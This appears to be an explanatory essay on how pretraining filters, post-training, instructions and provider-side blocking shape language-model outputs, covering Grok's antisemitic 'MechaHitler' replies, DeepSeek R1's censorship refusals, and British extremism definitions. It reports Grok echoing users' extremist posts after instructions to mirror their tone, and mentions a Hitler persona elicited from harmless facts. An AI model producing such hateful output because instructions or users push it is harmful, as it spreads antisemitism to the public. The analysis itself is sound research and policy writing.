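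On 8 July, the day before Grok 4's release, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed a change to code upstream of the model, saying the change had been live for about 16 hours. It had added instructions to be unafraid of offending the politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post being answered, which xAI said led Grok to echo users' extremist posts. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but Musk complained that instructions couldn't fully solve the problem because the foundation model contained too much "garbage". He promised to be more selective about training data.

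Both explanations could be right. If the weights stayed the same, as xAI's account implies, the instructions explain why Grok's behaviour changed overnight. But the instructions worked only because the model had already learned in training to write like a neo-Nazi. Filtering out neo-Nazi forums might not have prevented this, since Betley's team brought out a Hitler persona using harmless biographical facts, and Grok had users' posts to imitate.

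Users saw the combined effect of Grok's training corpus, its post-training, its instructions and the posts it was reading, so the incident is weak evidence about any one of them. To isolate the effect of the corpus, xAI would have to give the same instructions and posts to an otherwise identical model trained on filtered text.

### DeepSeek's refusals

Refusals raise the same difficulty. In early 2025, users found that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings. The app sometimes wrote an answer and then erased it, so some of the avoidance came from outside the model. People who ran the model, R1, on their own computers didn't have answers erased, but they still got refusals and answers that followed the Chinese government's position, which had to come from the model's weights.

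The weights reflect both pretraining and post-training. In a 2024 report, DeepSeek's developers describe removing "contentious content", such as values influenced by regional cultures, from the pretraining corpus of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. They thought this explained the model's weaker score on moral questions that they associated with American values. They didn't train an unfiltered version to check, and R1 was built on a later base model.

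Post-training probably explains most of R1's refusals. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity trained R1 further on about 40,000 prompts, covering some 300 topics censored in China, and the new version answered questions about them in detail. That amount of training is unlikely to restore a whole subject missing from the original training data. But the added examples also contained facts, so they may have supplied some of the knowledge.

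Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to distinguish political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. They tested seven models on 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half of them based on tweets censored in various countries. They then replaced each prompt with a mild question asking whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. From the two refusal rates they calculated

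susceptibility = 1 − (refusal rate on mild questions / refusal rate on original prompts)

For example, a model that refused 40% of the original prompts and 10% of the mild questions would have a susceptibility of 0.75, because three quarters of its refusals disappeared when the loaded wording was removed. Yadav and colleagues would count its refusals of the mild questions as censorship. They found that most of the models censored to some extent. Their measure may overcount, because a model could decline even a mild question about a subject such as terrorism for safety reasons.

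DeepSeek made one of the seven models by training Llama, which Meta had already pretrained, on R1's output. If this model refuses questions about China that the original Llama answers, DeepSeek's pretraining filter can't be the direct cause.

Some services block prompts before they reach the model. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) tested models from six providers on a guessing game that used encyclopaedia summaries. Two services hosted in China, Z.ai and Moonshot, rejected some long prompts with an error message that didn't identify the offending passage. The researchers needed 105 requests to find the passages that triggered Moonshot's filter, which let one prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row. Counting these errors as refusals would wrongly attribute the service's filtering to the model.

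### Britain's two definitions of extremism

Even a filter that follows an official definition exactly can go out of date when the definition changes. In 2011 the British government defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values", including democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance of different faiths. The definition also covered calls for the death of members of the armed forces. In March 2024 the government adopted the definition that Nikolaev and Mattheis later used in their audit, which requires both an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance and one of three aims.

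Critics of the 2011 wording argued that it could cover lawful dissent and conservative religious belief. Parliament's human rights committee complained in 2016 that the government had not defined non-violent extremism or British values precisely enough.

The government said its 2024 definition of extremism was more precise and would help officials decide which groups to fund or meet. The definition didn't change criminal law, but the archbishops of Canterbury and York warned that it threatened free speech and could disproportionately affect Muslims. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, objected to its focus on ideology rather than action and to the lack of safeguards for groups that ministers label extremist.

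The change can affect whether a document counts as extremist. A pamphlet by a peaceful anarchist who rejects the rule of law could be extremist under the 2011 definition but not the 2024 one. A website that gives neo-Nazis a platform without endorsing them might fall outside the 2011 definition but meet the 2024 one if its owner intended to help them destroy other people's rights. A classifier trained on labels from 2023 would keep applying the 2011 definition.

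### How an old filter shapes a new model

New definitions affect a corpus only when someone relabels the text, and developers often reuse existing labels and lists. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) trained a classifier to reproduce Perspective API's toxicity scores because the API limited requests and the project had billions of documents to score. The paper checked the match on 50,000 documents. The classifier can keep applying Perspective's definition of toxicity after the API closes.

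Reusing another project's labels can also change the boundary. The labels for Apertus came largely from *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), which rated text for five kinds of harm, including racial and religious bias. Public-domain text was scarce, and the project wanted to keep the vast majority of it. The Apertus team counted any document with a total score above zero as a toxic example, which erased the difference between mild and severe cases.

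Other developers use blocklists maintained by third parties. The filter in *From Data to Device* (2026) uses UT1, a blocklist of web addresses whose categories include "fake news" as well as pornography and malware. The people who maintain UT1 therefore decide which news sites are excluded from a German language model's training data.

Gaps in an older model's training data can also carry over to newer models. OpenAI generated some of GPT-6 Astra's training text with earlier models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a filter had removed a subject from those models' training data, the text they generated would probably contain little about it.

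Suppose 70% of a new corpus comes from an archive filtered in 2023, and that filter removed 40% of the pages by some religious minority. Even if nobody filters the new text, the corpus will have lost

0.7 × 0.4 = 28%

of that group's pages. (These numbers are invented.)

Tightening an old filter is easier than loosening it. The Apertus team looked up which websites had opted out of AI crawlers by January 2025 and deleted their pages from crawls going back to 2013, removing about 8% of its English tokens. A developer could apply a stricter definition of extremism to an old archive in the same way. The developer would need the deleted pages to apply a looser definition, and would have to return to the raw crawl if nobody had kept them.

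Developers can limit the influence of an old boundary without retraining from scratch. Post-training can teach a model that a definition has changed, though it may not fill large gaps in the model's knowledge. A chatbot can also read current web pages before it answers, which should help with missing facts, as it did for O'Brien's filtered models. But the search engine's filters would then influence what the model reads, and Grok's replies on X show that retrieved text can introduce extremism as well as correct an old omission.

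### Publishing filters and reviewing them

Publishing removal statistics takes little effort. *FLUX* (2026) reports that matching domains against the UT1 blocklist removed 12,057 documents, or 0.26% of the tokens in its sample, and that checking web addresses against three lists of suspicious words removed another 3,284 documents. A breakdown by blocklist category would show how much of the removed text was pornography and how much was supposed fake news.

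If developers publish the filter, spammers and propagandists could learn to avoid it. Publishing the removed text is riskier, because some of it may be illegal to distribute and a sorted collection of propaganda would help anyone who wanted to train a fanatical model. Developers could instead release only the web addresses and scores, or let approved researchers read a sample.

Outside reviewers can already grade what companies disclose. The *Google Transparency Report*, from the Stanford research centre CRFM, awards points for disclosures such as the name of a web crawler and how publishers can block it. A company with a politically biased filter could still earn such points if it disclosed enough about its data.

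To test for bias, reviewers would need to run the filter on text from before it was applied. Suppose it removes 1% of left-leaning documents and 2% of right-leaning ones. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about

7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

documents from each side. Running a filter on 4,600 documents costs very little. The expensive parts are finding labellers whom both sides trust and persuading the company to hand over its filter.

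A developer who doesn't want to choose a single definition could label each document under several and delete only those that meet all of them. In Nikolaev and Mattheis's audit, 37 of the documents Gemma 4 selected under the UK definition and Schmid's appeared under only one of the two, which corresponds to about 925,000 disputed documents in a corpus of 5 billion. That is few enough for a developer to keep them all without much effect on the size of the corpus, or to have people examine a good sample.

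Running several classifiers takes more compute than running one, but much less than pretraining a separate model for each definition. Deleting only the text that every definition covers would also leave in some text that many people consider extremist. A company that offers its model to the public in China would still have to apply the Chinese list, whatever other labels it kept.
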